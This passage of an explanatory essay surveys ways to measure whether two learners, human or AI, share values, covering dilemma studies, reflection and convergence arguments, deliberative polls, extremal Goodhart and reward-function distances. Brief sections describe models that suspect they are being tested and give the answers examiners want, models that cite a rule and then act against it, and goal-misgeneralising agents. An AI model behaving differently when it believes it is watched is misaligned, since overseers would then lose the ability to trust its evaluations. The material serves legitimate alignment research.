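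Next, the researcher checks that both learners understand the cases. The researcher can ask them what would happen under each option before asking which to choose, or include cases where the rules agree, written in the same unfamiliar style. McCoy and colleagues included such cases, and their models scored well on most of the sentences for which the shortcut gave the right answer.

Finally, the researcher reports agreement on the new cases separately from agreement on familiar ones. Suppose two learners answer 1,000 questions, of which ten are new, and disagree on five of the new ones and none of the others. They agree on 99.5 percent of all the questions but on only 50 percent of the new ones. If *s* is the share of new questions, and *d*ₙ and *d*ₒ are the rates of disagreement on new and familiar questions, then

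overall disagreement = *s* × *d*ₙ + (1 − *s*) × *d*ₒ.

Suppose two learners agree on every familiar question and on half of the new ones. If 1 percent of the test questions are new (*s* = 0.01), the learners will agree on 99.5 percent of the test. Even if they disagreed on every new question, they would still agree on 99 percent of it. But if a fifth of the situations they meet in use are new, and they agree on half of those, their overall agreement in use will be only 90 percent.

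Ten new questions are too few for a precise estimate. Five disagreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 81 percent, while 200 out of 400 would narrow the range to 45 to 55 percent. The researcher should also measure the noise floor again on the new questions, since a learner may answer unfamiliar questions less consistently.

Along with the average, the researcher should report the worst case, both across pairs of learners and across types of question. McCoy and colleagues' models looked consistent on passive sentences and very inconsistent on swapped ones, and combining the two would have obscured both results. The researcher should also state the number of learners, because the largest gap among 20 learners (190 pairs) will usually exceed the largest among three learners (three pairs).

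### Moral dilemmas in 42 countries

Researchers can also give people from different societies the same unusual dilemma. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 people's responses to three versions of the trolley problem. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert it to a track where it will kill one worker. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and the trolley stops only because it hits the one. In Footbridge, the bystander can push a large man into its path. Few participants can have faced anything like this, though many may have heard of the problem.

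In all 42 countries, people were most willing to sacrifice one person in Switch, less in Loop and least in Footbridge. The country averages were 81, 72 and 51 percent. The percentages varied considerably between countries, particularly in Footbridge. Every pair of countries therefore agrees perfectly on a measure that compares only the order of the three dilemmas, but many pairs differ on one that compares percentages.

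Neither measure shows whether individuals agree. In a country with exactly average responses, two people picked at random would give the same answer to Switch 69 percent of the time (0.81² + 0.19²) but to Footbridge only 50 percent of the time, as often as if they had answered at random. The participants were volunteers who had found a popular website, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third were young men with a college education. Their similar backgrounds may make countries look more alike than they are.

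### Whether the difference is in beliefs or skills

Two people with the same values may choose differently because they hold different beliefs. One may refuse to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley because she doubts that his body would stop it, while the other believes it would and pushes him. Differences in skill can also be mistaken for differences in values, since a model that can't follow a long dilemma may pick an option almost at random. Both problems are worse in new situations, because learners know less about them.

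Goal misgeneralisation partly avoids this objection, because the agent has to be competent at something. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that agents earned high rewards in nearly all conditions when the intended goal and an easier substitute coincided. When the goals conflicted, agents that failed at the intended goal still did well at the substitute. These agents could evidently navigate the maze, so poor navigation doesn't explain why they failed at the intended goal.

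Baines and colleagues have similar evidence from language models. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the model that had read about the charter could still recall its rules. It often used them to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the profitable ship.

The evidence is weaker when training has also made a model less coherent. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models that learned to like teams from either the American South or the coasts. Their political answers also changed, but in no consistent direction, and they expressed more support for both gun rights and abortion. The models sometimes contradicted themselves or dodged the question, so incoherence may explain part of the change. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* checks for this by measuring capability and coherence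 along with misalignment, and by comparing each model with one trained on matching harmless data.

Stating the facts in the question also helps. If two doctors disagree about a new drug, one of them may simply expect more deaths from it. Telling both that it kills one patient in 1,000 and cures 300 makes that explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out, because a learner may not believe the stated facts.

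### Models that suspect a test

A model may also doubt that the situation is real. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic said makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can make a comparison overstate or understate agreement. If two models both recognise a test and give the answers they think the examiners want, they will agree on the test but may differ elsewhere. If only one recognises it, they may seem to have different values even though they would act alike in real use.

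This problem is especially likely in tests of novel situations. A request to assign trading ships under an invented charter looks like an experiment. Copying a request from real use makes it look ordinary, but the models are then more likely to find it familiar. A researcher can report agreement separately for cases where neither model says it suspects a test, though a model might suspect one without saying so.

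People who know they are in a study may also adjust their answers. Awad and colleagues found that people endorsed sacrifice less in countries where it is hard to form new relationships, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three dilemmas. Earlier research had found that people who endorse sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues suggest that the pressure to seem trustworthy could lead people to hide an unpopular view or make the view unthinkable to them. Only the second would be a difference in values, but people would give the same answers to the dilemmas in both cases.

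## Testing agreement after reflection

Testing agreement after reflection means comparing the judgements that learners reach after thinking a dilemma over, since a learner may not stand by its first answer to a strange one. For example, two friends might both refuse at first to push the man off the footbridge, but after an hour's thought one might change her mind while the other does not.

### Values as what survives more thought

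Several philosophers have defined what is valuable, or good for a person, by what an improved version of that person would want. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it, meaning to want to want it, under the ideal condition of having imagined it as fully as possible. Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of someone would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk because he doesn't realise he is dehydrated. His informed self would want him to choose clear fluids, which are easier to digest. Michael Smith holds that people have reason to do what their fully rational selves would want them to do, and he expects fully rational people to agree.

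In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied this idea to AI. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree strongly enough.

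Yudkowsky also named some ways a person's reflection can be hard to predict or use. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if they weren't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, so it compares a learner with its own later self rather than with another learner.

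### What reflection is supposed to remove

The main argument for this measure is that it discounts mistakes and unexamined habits. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred actually hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded. Counting the plan as one of Fred's values would misrepresent him. In Carlsmith's milder case, someone prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and pays each time she swaps a ticket for one she prefers. If she noticed that her preferences form a circle, she would probably drop one of them.

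Suppose two sisters answer 100 moral questions and disagree on 20. On eight of these, one sister has a fact wrong. On another six, one is repeating a rule she learned in school and would abandon if she thought about it. If reflection corrects all 14 answers, their agreement rises from 80 to 94 percent.

Reflection can also reveal disagreement. Suppose squeamishness leads both sisters to say no to ten questions about organ donation, but only one of them would still say no after thinking it over. Their agreement would then be 84 percent, close to the original 80, but most of their disagreements would be new.

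### Carlsmith's objection

Different ways of reflecting may lead to different values. Carlsmith, who has been sympathetic to defining values by reflection, argues that choosing a way to reflect already requires a value judgement.

Carlsmith points out that human values, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together. Reflection is supposed to turn them into definite values, so a researcher has no separate record of a person's goals to check the result against. If people stored their goals in one place, as a simple machine might, the researcher could give someone more information and check that the goals stayed the same.

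Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist may see the novel as brainwashing before reading it, but would see it as an insight afterwards. The altruist's values after ideal reflection therefore depend partly on whether that reflection includes reading the novel. Requiring people to learn everything doesn't solve the problem, because the order in which they learn it may still matter. A fully informed person might also need a mind so large that they could no longer explain their wishes to their original self.

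People allowed to choose how they reflect may be torn between methods, or choose one they would later regret. Letting their ideal selves choose is circular, since one first has to decide which selves are ideal. A person's approval of a method after using it is also weak evidence in its favour, because a process that turned someone into a paperclip maximiser could easily leave that person grateful for it.

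Carlsmith still sees a use for reflection. Many methods of reflecting might agree on a great deal. For example, hardly any plausible future version of Carlsmith would devote itself to producing helium. Carlsmith suggests treating these reflected selves as advisers, whose authority a person can accept or reject.

This objection weakens the claim that reflected values are a learner's real ones more than it weakens a comparison between two learners. A researcher can say that the learners agree on 90 percent of questions after reflecting by a stated method, without claiming that the method is ideal. The result is more convincing if several methods give similar figures, but choosing the methods still takes judgement. For example, a method that requires calm will give less weight to anger at injustice.

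### Whether reflection brings minds together

Soares expects small differences in how minds reflect to produce large differences in what they end up wanting. He imagines an AI that is kind to people it can see through its camera but not to people far away. If it notices the inconsistency, it might extend its kindness to everyone or stop being kind at all. Two such AIs could behave alike for years and then resolve the inconsistency in opposite ways.

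He also gives the example of a person who enjoys mocking the other side but has a slight doubt about it. After enough thought, the doubt can outweigh the pleasure, even though the pleasure was stronger at first. A motive's strength before reflection is therefore a poor guide to whether it will survive.

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose two learners' values start a distance *g* apart, and each round of reflection multiplies the distance by *a*. After *n* rounds, the distance is

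*aⁿ* × *g*.

After ten rounds, a gap of 10 points shrinks to about 1 if *a* is 0.8 and grows to about 62 if *a* is 1.2. Someone who believes in convergence expects the first pattern, and Soares fears something like the second. Real reflection may be less regular, with learners converging on most questions but diverging on a few important ones.

A believer in convergence can reply that a learner judges changes to its values by the values it already has. An AI that cares about the people it sees would think it bad to lose that care, so it has a reason to resolve the conflict by extending its kindness. Soares answers that the AI might come to see kindness as a tool for getting cooperation, and replace it with another that works as well. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the AI already cares about people for their own sake when it begins to reflect.

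Soares also mentions people who read some philosophy and commit themselves to religion or nihilism, which he considers a mistake. A believer in convergence could say that these people stopped too early, and that more reading would bring many of them back. But that reply is always available, whatever people conclude, so a test has to fix the length of reflection in advance. Even if people did converge, the reason might be the human brain they share. (Carlsmith has asked elsewhere whether people's own values would diverge from each other's on reflection.)

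### How to compare two learners after reflection

The researcher chooses the questions, preferably contested ones, and gathers the relevant facts and the best arguments on each side. People with opposing views should check that the material is fair. Each learner then reflects on the same material several times, in a different random order each time, and ends each round by giving a final answer to every question.

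Every run should start from the learner's original state. This is easy with an AI model, because a laboratory can use a fresh copy with no memory of earlier runs. People remember earlier sessions, so a researcher studying twins could instead recruit many pairs and test each pair once. In half the pairs, both twins would get the material in the same order, and in the other half, they would get it in opposite orders. The difference in agreement between the two groups would show how much the order matters.

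The disagreement rate between two learners after reflection is informative only when compared with the rate between runs of the same learner, which is the noise floor. Suppose two models reflect on 100 yes/no questions. Two runs of the same model agree on 80 percent of the questions, and runs of different models agree on 78 percent. The 78 percent is little evidence that the models have different values, because even runs of the same model disagree on 20 percent of the questions.

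A gap of 2 points is stronger evidence of a real difference when each model reflects more times. If each model reflected only twice, the standard error of the gap would be about 2 points, so chance could easily produce it. With ten runs each, the error would be less than half a point, and the gap would reflect a real but small difference, such as the models reaching opposite conclusions on 2 of the 100 questions.

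Here is how to read some other invented results for yes/no questions:

| Agreement between runs of one learner | Agreement between the two learners | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 78 percent | Little evidence of different values |
| 95 percent | 78 percent | The learners consistently reach different conclusions on some questions |
| 52 percent | 51 percent | Reflection settles almost nothing for either learner |
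| 97 percent | 96 percent | The learners reach the same conclusions, though shared arguments or a wish to please could be the cause |

The researcher should also report how often the learners agreed before reflecting, and have each learner answer again without new material. Otherwise, ordinary changes between two sessions may look like effects of reflection.

### What deliberative polls show about reflection

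*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *full-consideration* attitudes for the views people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Nobody can observe these attitudes, but deliberative polls are designed to bring people closer to them. The organisers survey a representative sample, give participants balanced briefings, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey.

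*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll of 526 American voters who met for a long weekend in Dallas in 2019. They rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, and Republicans and Democrats were strongly polarised on 26 of them. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without taking part.

| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
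|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protections for immigrants brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| A Green New Deal | 3.5 → 2.96 | 8.1 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On refugees, both parties moved in the same direction, and the gap narrowed because Republicans moved further. On the Green New Deal, the gap widened slightly, though not significantly. The result also depends on the definition of coming together, since Fishkin and colleagues include cases in which both parties end up on the same side of the midpoint, even if their averages have moved further apart.

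Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that, by a stricter standard, the distance between the parties shrank significantly on 20 of the 26 proposals. But when the organisers surveyed them again ten months later, the participants' overall policy views had largely moved back towards where they started. Compared with the control group, the lasting effect appeared to be close to zero.

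A different measure suggests that the weekend did have a lasting effect. A year afterwards, the gap in voting intentions between Joe Biden and Donald Trump was 28.2 percentage points among participants and 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. They also argue that opinions fade because people return to their usual company and news, so the views people hold soon after deliberating are the considered ones. That is reasonable for consulting the public about a policy, but a view that disappears within ten months is weaker evidence of someone's values, so a researcher studying values should test people again later.

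Party averages also don't show how individuals changed. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured whether deliberation changed people's positions relative to one another. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of people who stay in the same order minus the share who swap places:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

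The rank correlation *τ* equals 1 if everyone keeps their place in the order, even if the whole group moves towards one side. In an online poll of 6,342 people in 32 countries about rules for virtual worlds, the median *τ* across 71 questions was 0.248, which means about 62 percent of pairs of people stayed in the same order. In the control group, which only answered the survey twice, it was 0.296, or about 65 percent of pairs. A second poll, on generative AI, gave 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls.

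Most of the reshuffling therefore happened without any organised deliberation. People in the control group may have thought about the questions on their own, but some of the change was probably noise. Someone who looked only at the participants would greatly overestimate how much the discussions changed their relative positions.

Deliberation didn't always reduce disagreement either. In the first poll, the variance of participants' opinions fell on 43 questions and rose on 28, while in the control group it rose on only two. In the second poll, the variance of participants' opinions fell on 40 of 44 questions. Both polls measured opinions about policy, which depend on beliefs as well as values, so they can't show whether people's basic values would converge.

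### Philosophers asked to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the questions affected professional philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's, though one might expect training in moral argument to make judgements less dependent on such accidents. They then tried to reduce the effect in a second experiment.

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with other graduate degrees judged pairs of trolley problems. One problem in each pair was Switch, and in about half the pairs the other was Push, a version of Footbridge. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

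Among participants who saw Switch first, 24 percent rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45 percent of those who saw Push first. A researcher who gave one order to one group and the other order to a similar group would find a difference of 21 percentage points, even if both groups had the same values.

The participants asked to reflect took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. They rated Push and a similar case with a trapdoor alike 39 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for participants without the instructions. So reflection changed their judgements, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that it made them less sensitive to the order of the cases. Philosophers were as sensitive to order as the others, and so were participants who said they already had a stable opinion.

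Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some people and a gamble that might save everyone or no one. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but 32 percent did when equivalent options were worded in terms of lives saved.

General principles may be steadier than judgements about cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases affected whether philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The effect did not appear again in 2015, when 59 percent accepted the doctrine with one order and 62 percent with the other. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research confirmed the order effects on philosophers'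 judgements of cases.

A minute or two of thought is much less reflection than Lewis or Yudkowsky had in mind. But philosophers familiar with the trolley problem have presumably thought about it for much longer, and they still showed order effects. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a short period of reflection removes these effects.

### Extended reasoning in language models

Giving a language model more time to reason is easy, but its reasoning may cover only part of what philosophers mean by reflection. GYROval's comparison of models with and without step-by-step reasoning suggests that extra thinking alone rarely reverses a choice. The comparison doesn't show how the models would respond to new facts or to good arguments against their choices.

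Khan and colleagues found a larger effect when they asked a model to explain its reasoning before rating cover letters. The two results are compatible because a rating can move from 7 to 6 without changing which of two letters the model would choose. Researchers who compare values after reflection should therefore specify whether they are comparing choices or ratings.

A model can also mention a value in its written reasoning without acting on it, as when Baines and colleagues' model quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship. A test that compared only the arguments in two models' reasoning could count them as agreeing when their choices differed, so it has to compare their final choices too.

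*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* found that a model's resistance to pressure depended partly on how early in training it had acquired its opinions, so resistance is not necessarily a sign of better reasons. Two models could therefore give the same answers before reflection and different ones afterwards.

### How reflection can mislead

Suppose a model always adopts the side of whichever argument it reads last. Two such models will agree on every question if they read the arguments in the same order, but only half the time if each reads them in its own random order. A single session could make them look identical or very different. Running each model several times, with the arguments reshuffled each time, would reveal the problem, because each model would agree with itself only half the time.

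Random order doesn't help if both models infer which answer the researcher hopes for and give it. Each model's answers would then be consistent, and the two models would agree, whatever their values. The researcher can hide any preference, or appear to favour yes in some runs and no in others and check whether the answers change to match. People may also want to please others, which is one reason the deliberative poll in Dallas collected final opinions in confidential questionnaires and held no votes in the groups.

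Shared arguments are harder to deal with because they are part of what reflection requires. Fishkin and colleagues describe the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's worry that groups become more extreme when they hear one-sided arguments. Goyal and colleagues used a language model to score each statement in a third poll, of 617 American participants in 116 groups, from 0 for opposition to 2 for support. When a group's average score was one point higher, its members' opinions shifted 1.6 points more toward support on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who had said nothing on the topic, the difference was 1.2 points.

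This doesn't prove that the discussion caused the shift, since the briefings could have influenced both what people said and what they later thought. The link was stronger when speakers supported their views with examples, which suggests that people weren't simply following the majority. But two people in the same group could still end up agreeing because of what people happened to say there.

A researcher can check for this by having several writers each prepare a briefing and varying which one each learner reads. If two learners agree on 95 percent of questions after reading the same briefing but on 80 percent after reading different ones, much of their agreement depends on the briefing. The researcher should then compare the 80 percent with how often a single learner gives the same answer after reading different briefings.

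If a learner's conclusions keep changing with the order or the briefing, no matter how fair the material is, its values may not settle the question. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should leave options open where humanity's wishes are this unpredictable. A researcher can likewise record the question as unsettled for that learner, instead of treating its most frequent answer as its real view.

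## Comparing the outcomes each learner would bring about

Two learners can agree on nearly every question, even after a year of reflection, and still build very different worlds. This is because a questionnaire offers only a few options that somebody thought of in advance, while a very powerful learner chooses among far more, including some that nobody has seen before.

To write outcome loss as a formula, let *U* be the worth of an outcome by the first learner's values, *a* the outcome that learner would choose and *b* the outcome the other would choose. Then

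outcome loss = *U*(*a*) − *U*(*b*).

The units of *U* are arbitrary, so researchers usually report the loss as a share of *U*(*a*) or the range between the best and worst possible outcomes. The loss can also be larger in one direction than the other. Suppose Rosa wants a shared garden to have roses and a bench, while Ben wants only the bench. Ben loses nothing if Rosa designs the garden, but Rosa may lose her roses if Ben does.

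### Two councillors with similar values

Suppose two councillors, A and B, care only about parks and libraries. If *x* is how much a town has of parks and *y* how much it has of libraries, A rates the town at 0.6*x* + 0.4*y* and B rates it at 0.4*x* + 0.6*y*. Rich towns have more of both, so parks and libraries correlate at 0.9 across towns. If they also vary equally, the correlation between the councillors' ratings is

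(0.48 + 0.52 × 0.9) / (0.52 + 0.48 × 0.9) = 0.996.

If the amounts follow a bell curve and someone picks two towns at random, A and B will prefer the same one about 97 percent of the time.

Now suppose a town gives B a fixed budget to divide between parks and libraries. Every pound for parks is a pound less for libraries, so the two goods correlate at −1. Replacing 0.9 with −1 in the formula gives −1, which means that A and B rank the possible budgets in opposite orders. B spends everything on libraries, which gives A 0.4, or 67 percent of the 0.6 it could have had. This is also the worst possible budget by A's values, so it scores 0 percent on a scale from A's worst budget to its best.

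This assumes that the tenth park is worth as much as the first. If the benefit of each good instead grows with the square root of the spending on it, B puts 69 percent of the budget into libraries and 31 percent into parks. A would have done the reverse, but B's choice still gives A 92 percent of the value that A's own choice would have. The weights are the same in both cases, so the loss depends on how benefits grow with spending as well as on how much the councillors' weights differ.

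| How benefits grow with spending | B's weights for parks and libraries | What A gets, as a share of its best |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.4 and 0.6 | 67 percent |
| With the square root | 0.4 and 0.6 | 92 percent |
| In proportion, until a good has 40 percent of the budget | 0.4 and 0.6 | 100 percent |
| With the square root | 0 and 1 | 55 percent |
| A needs some of both goods to get any benefit | 0 and 1 | 0 percent |

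The last row resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, because something essential is missing altogether. Katja Grace expected learned errors to be more like the wrong weights in the first two rows.

### Extremal Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises for it. *Extremal Goodhart* is a version for very strong optimisation. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith calls it the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument that value is fragile. Two sets of values may agree closely over a limited range of options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the two may disagree. The option that one set ranks best could then be no better than a random one by the other's standards, and a random arrangement of matter is probably worth very little.

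Strong search isn't enough to cause this. If B picked its favourite from a million existing towns, A would on average rate that town 4.84 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 4.86 for A's own favourite. The councillors' choices diverged only when the budget forced them to trade one good for the other. Carlsmith says the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why the agreement breaks down. Scarcity is one possible reason.

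An outcome can also still have value for one learner when the two disagree. A and B ranked the budgets in opposite orders, yet A still got two thirds of its best result because it values libraries too. A would end up with nearly nothing only if B found an option with almost nothing that A values.

To test for this, a laboratory can have each of two models pick the best plan from sets of 10, 1,000 and 100,000, then have the other model rate the pick. If the loss grows with the size of the set, the models' values diverge at the extremes. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a small version of this test, in which reward models scored each other's favourites among 16 answers.

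### Whether people are a danger to one another

Carlsmith asks what follows if one applies the argument for fragility to people as well as to AI. It then has four premises:

1. Someone, or something, will optimise the future extremely hard for what it values.
2. Under optimisation that hard, values slightly different from yours lead to a future that is nearly worthless to you.
3. Other people's values differ slightly from yours.
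4. They would still differ after everyone had reflected.

If all four are true, you should fear a future in another person's hands roughly as much as one run by an AI that wants only paperclips. You also couldn't trust your later self, because your values may shift a little when you read a book or fall in love. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says Yudkowsky doesn't either, but he wants to know what prevents people who accept the reasoning about AI from reaching it.

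The premise about extreme optimisation comes from Yudkowsky's usual account of the future, and extremal Goodhart is the reason to believe the premise about slight differences. As an example of differences between people, Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experience forever, or with one in which everyone lives inside a machine that simulates a good life. Yudkowsky uses both as examples of a future that has lost its value.

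The blogger Scott Alexander uses the San Francisco area's train network to illustrate how people can agree now and diverge later. Every line shares the same track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger between those stops can take any train. Beyond West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs. Moral systems similarly agree that it is good to give to charity and bad to steal from the poor, because people built them to fit the same familiar cases. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality would have everyone sing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

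Most optimists about people would reject the fourth premise and say that human values converge on reflection. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended". People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, but nobody has shown that this is enough to make their values converge. Soares expects an AI's goals to depend on how it resolves the conflicts in its tangled mind, and Carlsmith replies that human minds are tangled too. Yudkowsky says that reality corrects false beliefs but not unusual goals, and this applies to people as well as machines. Even utilitarians who agree that pleasure is all that matters might disagree about which kind of pleasure is best.

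The deliberative polls don't supply the missing defence, because they measured opinions about policy. But nobody has shown that people would remain far apart, so the fourth premise is undefended too. The argument therefore works better as a test of consistency than as a reason to fear other people. Someone who thinks that small differences are disastrous has to explain why differences between people are an exception, and that explanation may also apply to some AI systems.

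Carlsmith also doubts that we should judge anyone by how much we would like the universe after they had become superintelligent, turned their motives into one consistent set of goals and rearranged the galaxies to suit them. No one has ever had to meet this standard to be a good colleague or citizen. Carlsmith thinks that even then, a great many people would create a universe far better than one full of paperclips.

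### Saturation and shared power

One reply is that many wants *saturate*, meaning they stop growing once someone has enough. A person who wants a good life for their family can have it with a tiny fraction of a galaxy, and might leave the rest for more generous aims. In the third row of the table, both councillors want no more of either good after 40 percent of the budget, and A loses nothing. Carlsmith considers saturation another convenient assumption about people. He also asks whether developers could give AI values that saturate, if saturation solves the problem.

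Learners that give weight to each other's values also produce better outcomes for each other. If B gave A's values as much weight as its own, it would split the budget equally, and with square-root returns A would get 98 percent of its best result instead of 92 percent.

Outcome loss also depends on who controls what, which is part of what Turner called the dynamics. If each councillor controls half the budget, instead of B controlling all of it, A spends its half on parks and B spends its half on libraries. A's share rises from 67 to 83 percent when benefits are proportional to spending, and from 92 to 98 percent with square-root returns. Carlsmith points out that people have never shared a single set of goals. They live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep their neighbours from acting as dictators.

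Shared power protects only those who have some of it, so a balance among many AI systems with different goals may do people no good if none of the systems cares about them and they have nothing to trade. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay warned against taking this concern too far. If every newcomer with different values made the world worse for those already in it, population growth would be a threat, yet it seems to have made most people better off. This is a good reply when newcomers trade and obey the law, but it is weaker when they are strong enough that they don't have to.

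### Comparing reward functions directly

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* plays the role of *U*. It gives a number to each step an agent takes, from a state *s*, by an action *a*, to a new state *s′*. One way to compare two reward functions is to train an agent on each and watch what the agents do. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent will still go to A, as the user wants, but if A later becomes unavailable, it will go to C, the user's least favourite.

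Comparing the raw reward numbers doesn't work either, because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences. The same is true of *potential shaping*, which adds reward for moving to a better position and subtracts it for moving away. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points per parcel, and a second version also gains a point for every metre it moves closer to the address and loses a point for every metre it moves away. The extra points add up to the same total on every route between the same two places, so the best route doesn't change.

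Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores these differences. It first removes the shaping by replacing each reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) with

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + E[*γR*(*s′*, *A*, *S′*) − *R*(*s*, *A*, *S′*) − *γR*(*S*, *A*, *S′*)].

Here *S*, *S′* and *A* are states and actions drawn at random, E is the average over those draws, and *γ* is how much a reward keeps of its worth when it comes one step later. The formula adds the average reward for leaving the new state and subtracts the average for leaving the old one, which cancels any payment for position alone. EPIC then computes the correlation *ρ* between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of steps. The distance is

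√((1 − *ρ*)/2),

which is 0 for reward functions that differ only in scale or shaping and 1 for opposite ones.

In one example, two reward functions for a small grid led to the same best route when the agent never slipped, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the agent could slip, one of them made a detour around a cliff worthwhile.

The result depends on which steps go into the sample. By the correlation formula, the two councillors are 0.05 apart over existing towns and 1 apart over ways of dividing a budget. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It matched the true reward function except near one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. With a sample from random exploration, Mirage was 0.017 from the true reward function, closer than two learned reward functions that trained good agents. But agents trained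 on Mirage scored about −30, against about −5 for agents trained on the true reward function. When the sample mixed random moves with an expert's, it included the remote spot more often, and Mirage's distance rose to 0.397.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC's broad sample includes steps unlike any the learned reward functions were trained on, where the rewards they assign are inaccurate.

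### What the distances guarantee about loss

Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits outcome loss. If each agent does the best it can by its own reward function, the loss by the first one's rewards is at most

16*K* × (size of the first one's rewards) × EPIC distance / (1 − *γ*),

where *K* is larger when the sample contains too few of the steps that the agents would take. This limit can be very loose. With *γ* at 0.99 and *K* at 1, a distance of 0.05 guarantees only that the total loss is below 80 times the size of the rewards.

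*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) criticises the limit because it depends on the size of the rewards. Rewards can be very large even when an agent has little to gain or lose, for instance because most of their size comes from shaping. *STARC* instead compares the loss with the difference between the best and worst results an agent could achieve, and proves that EPIC gives no guarantee when the loss is measured this way.

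"STARC: A General Framework for Quantifying Differences Between Reward Functions" proposes a family of distances that ignore scale, shaping and how reward is split among the states an action might lead to, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, giving 10 points for one and 0 for the other is worth the same on average as giving 5 for each, so STARC treats the two reward functions as equal. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all possible *policies*, or ways of behaving, in the same order.

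STARC limits the loss from both sides. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the second reward function rates at least as highly. By the first reward function, the loss is never more than

*u* × (best possible result − worst possible result) × STARC distance,

where *u* is a constant. There is also always some such replacement whose loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both enough to rule out a large loss and necessary for doing so. Any other distance with both guarantees must agree with STARC to within constant factors.

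STARC can give a lower limit because it takes account of how the environment works. Gleave and colleagues had noted that no distance can guarantee a loss in every environment, since no policy loses anything where actions make no difference. Both STARC limits are on the worst-case loss, and the policy that the other learner would actually choose may lose much less.

In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. Estimates are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two reward functions that differed only in shaping, although the true distance was 0. Sampling noise probably caused the error. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order of distance from the original.

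### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward function

EPIC and STARC need both learners' reward functions as inputs. A developer has the reward function of a reward model, but not of a person or a finished assistant, and would have to infer those from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer can't determine someone's reward function from behaviour alone, even if the observer knows what that person would do in every situation.

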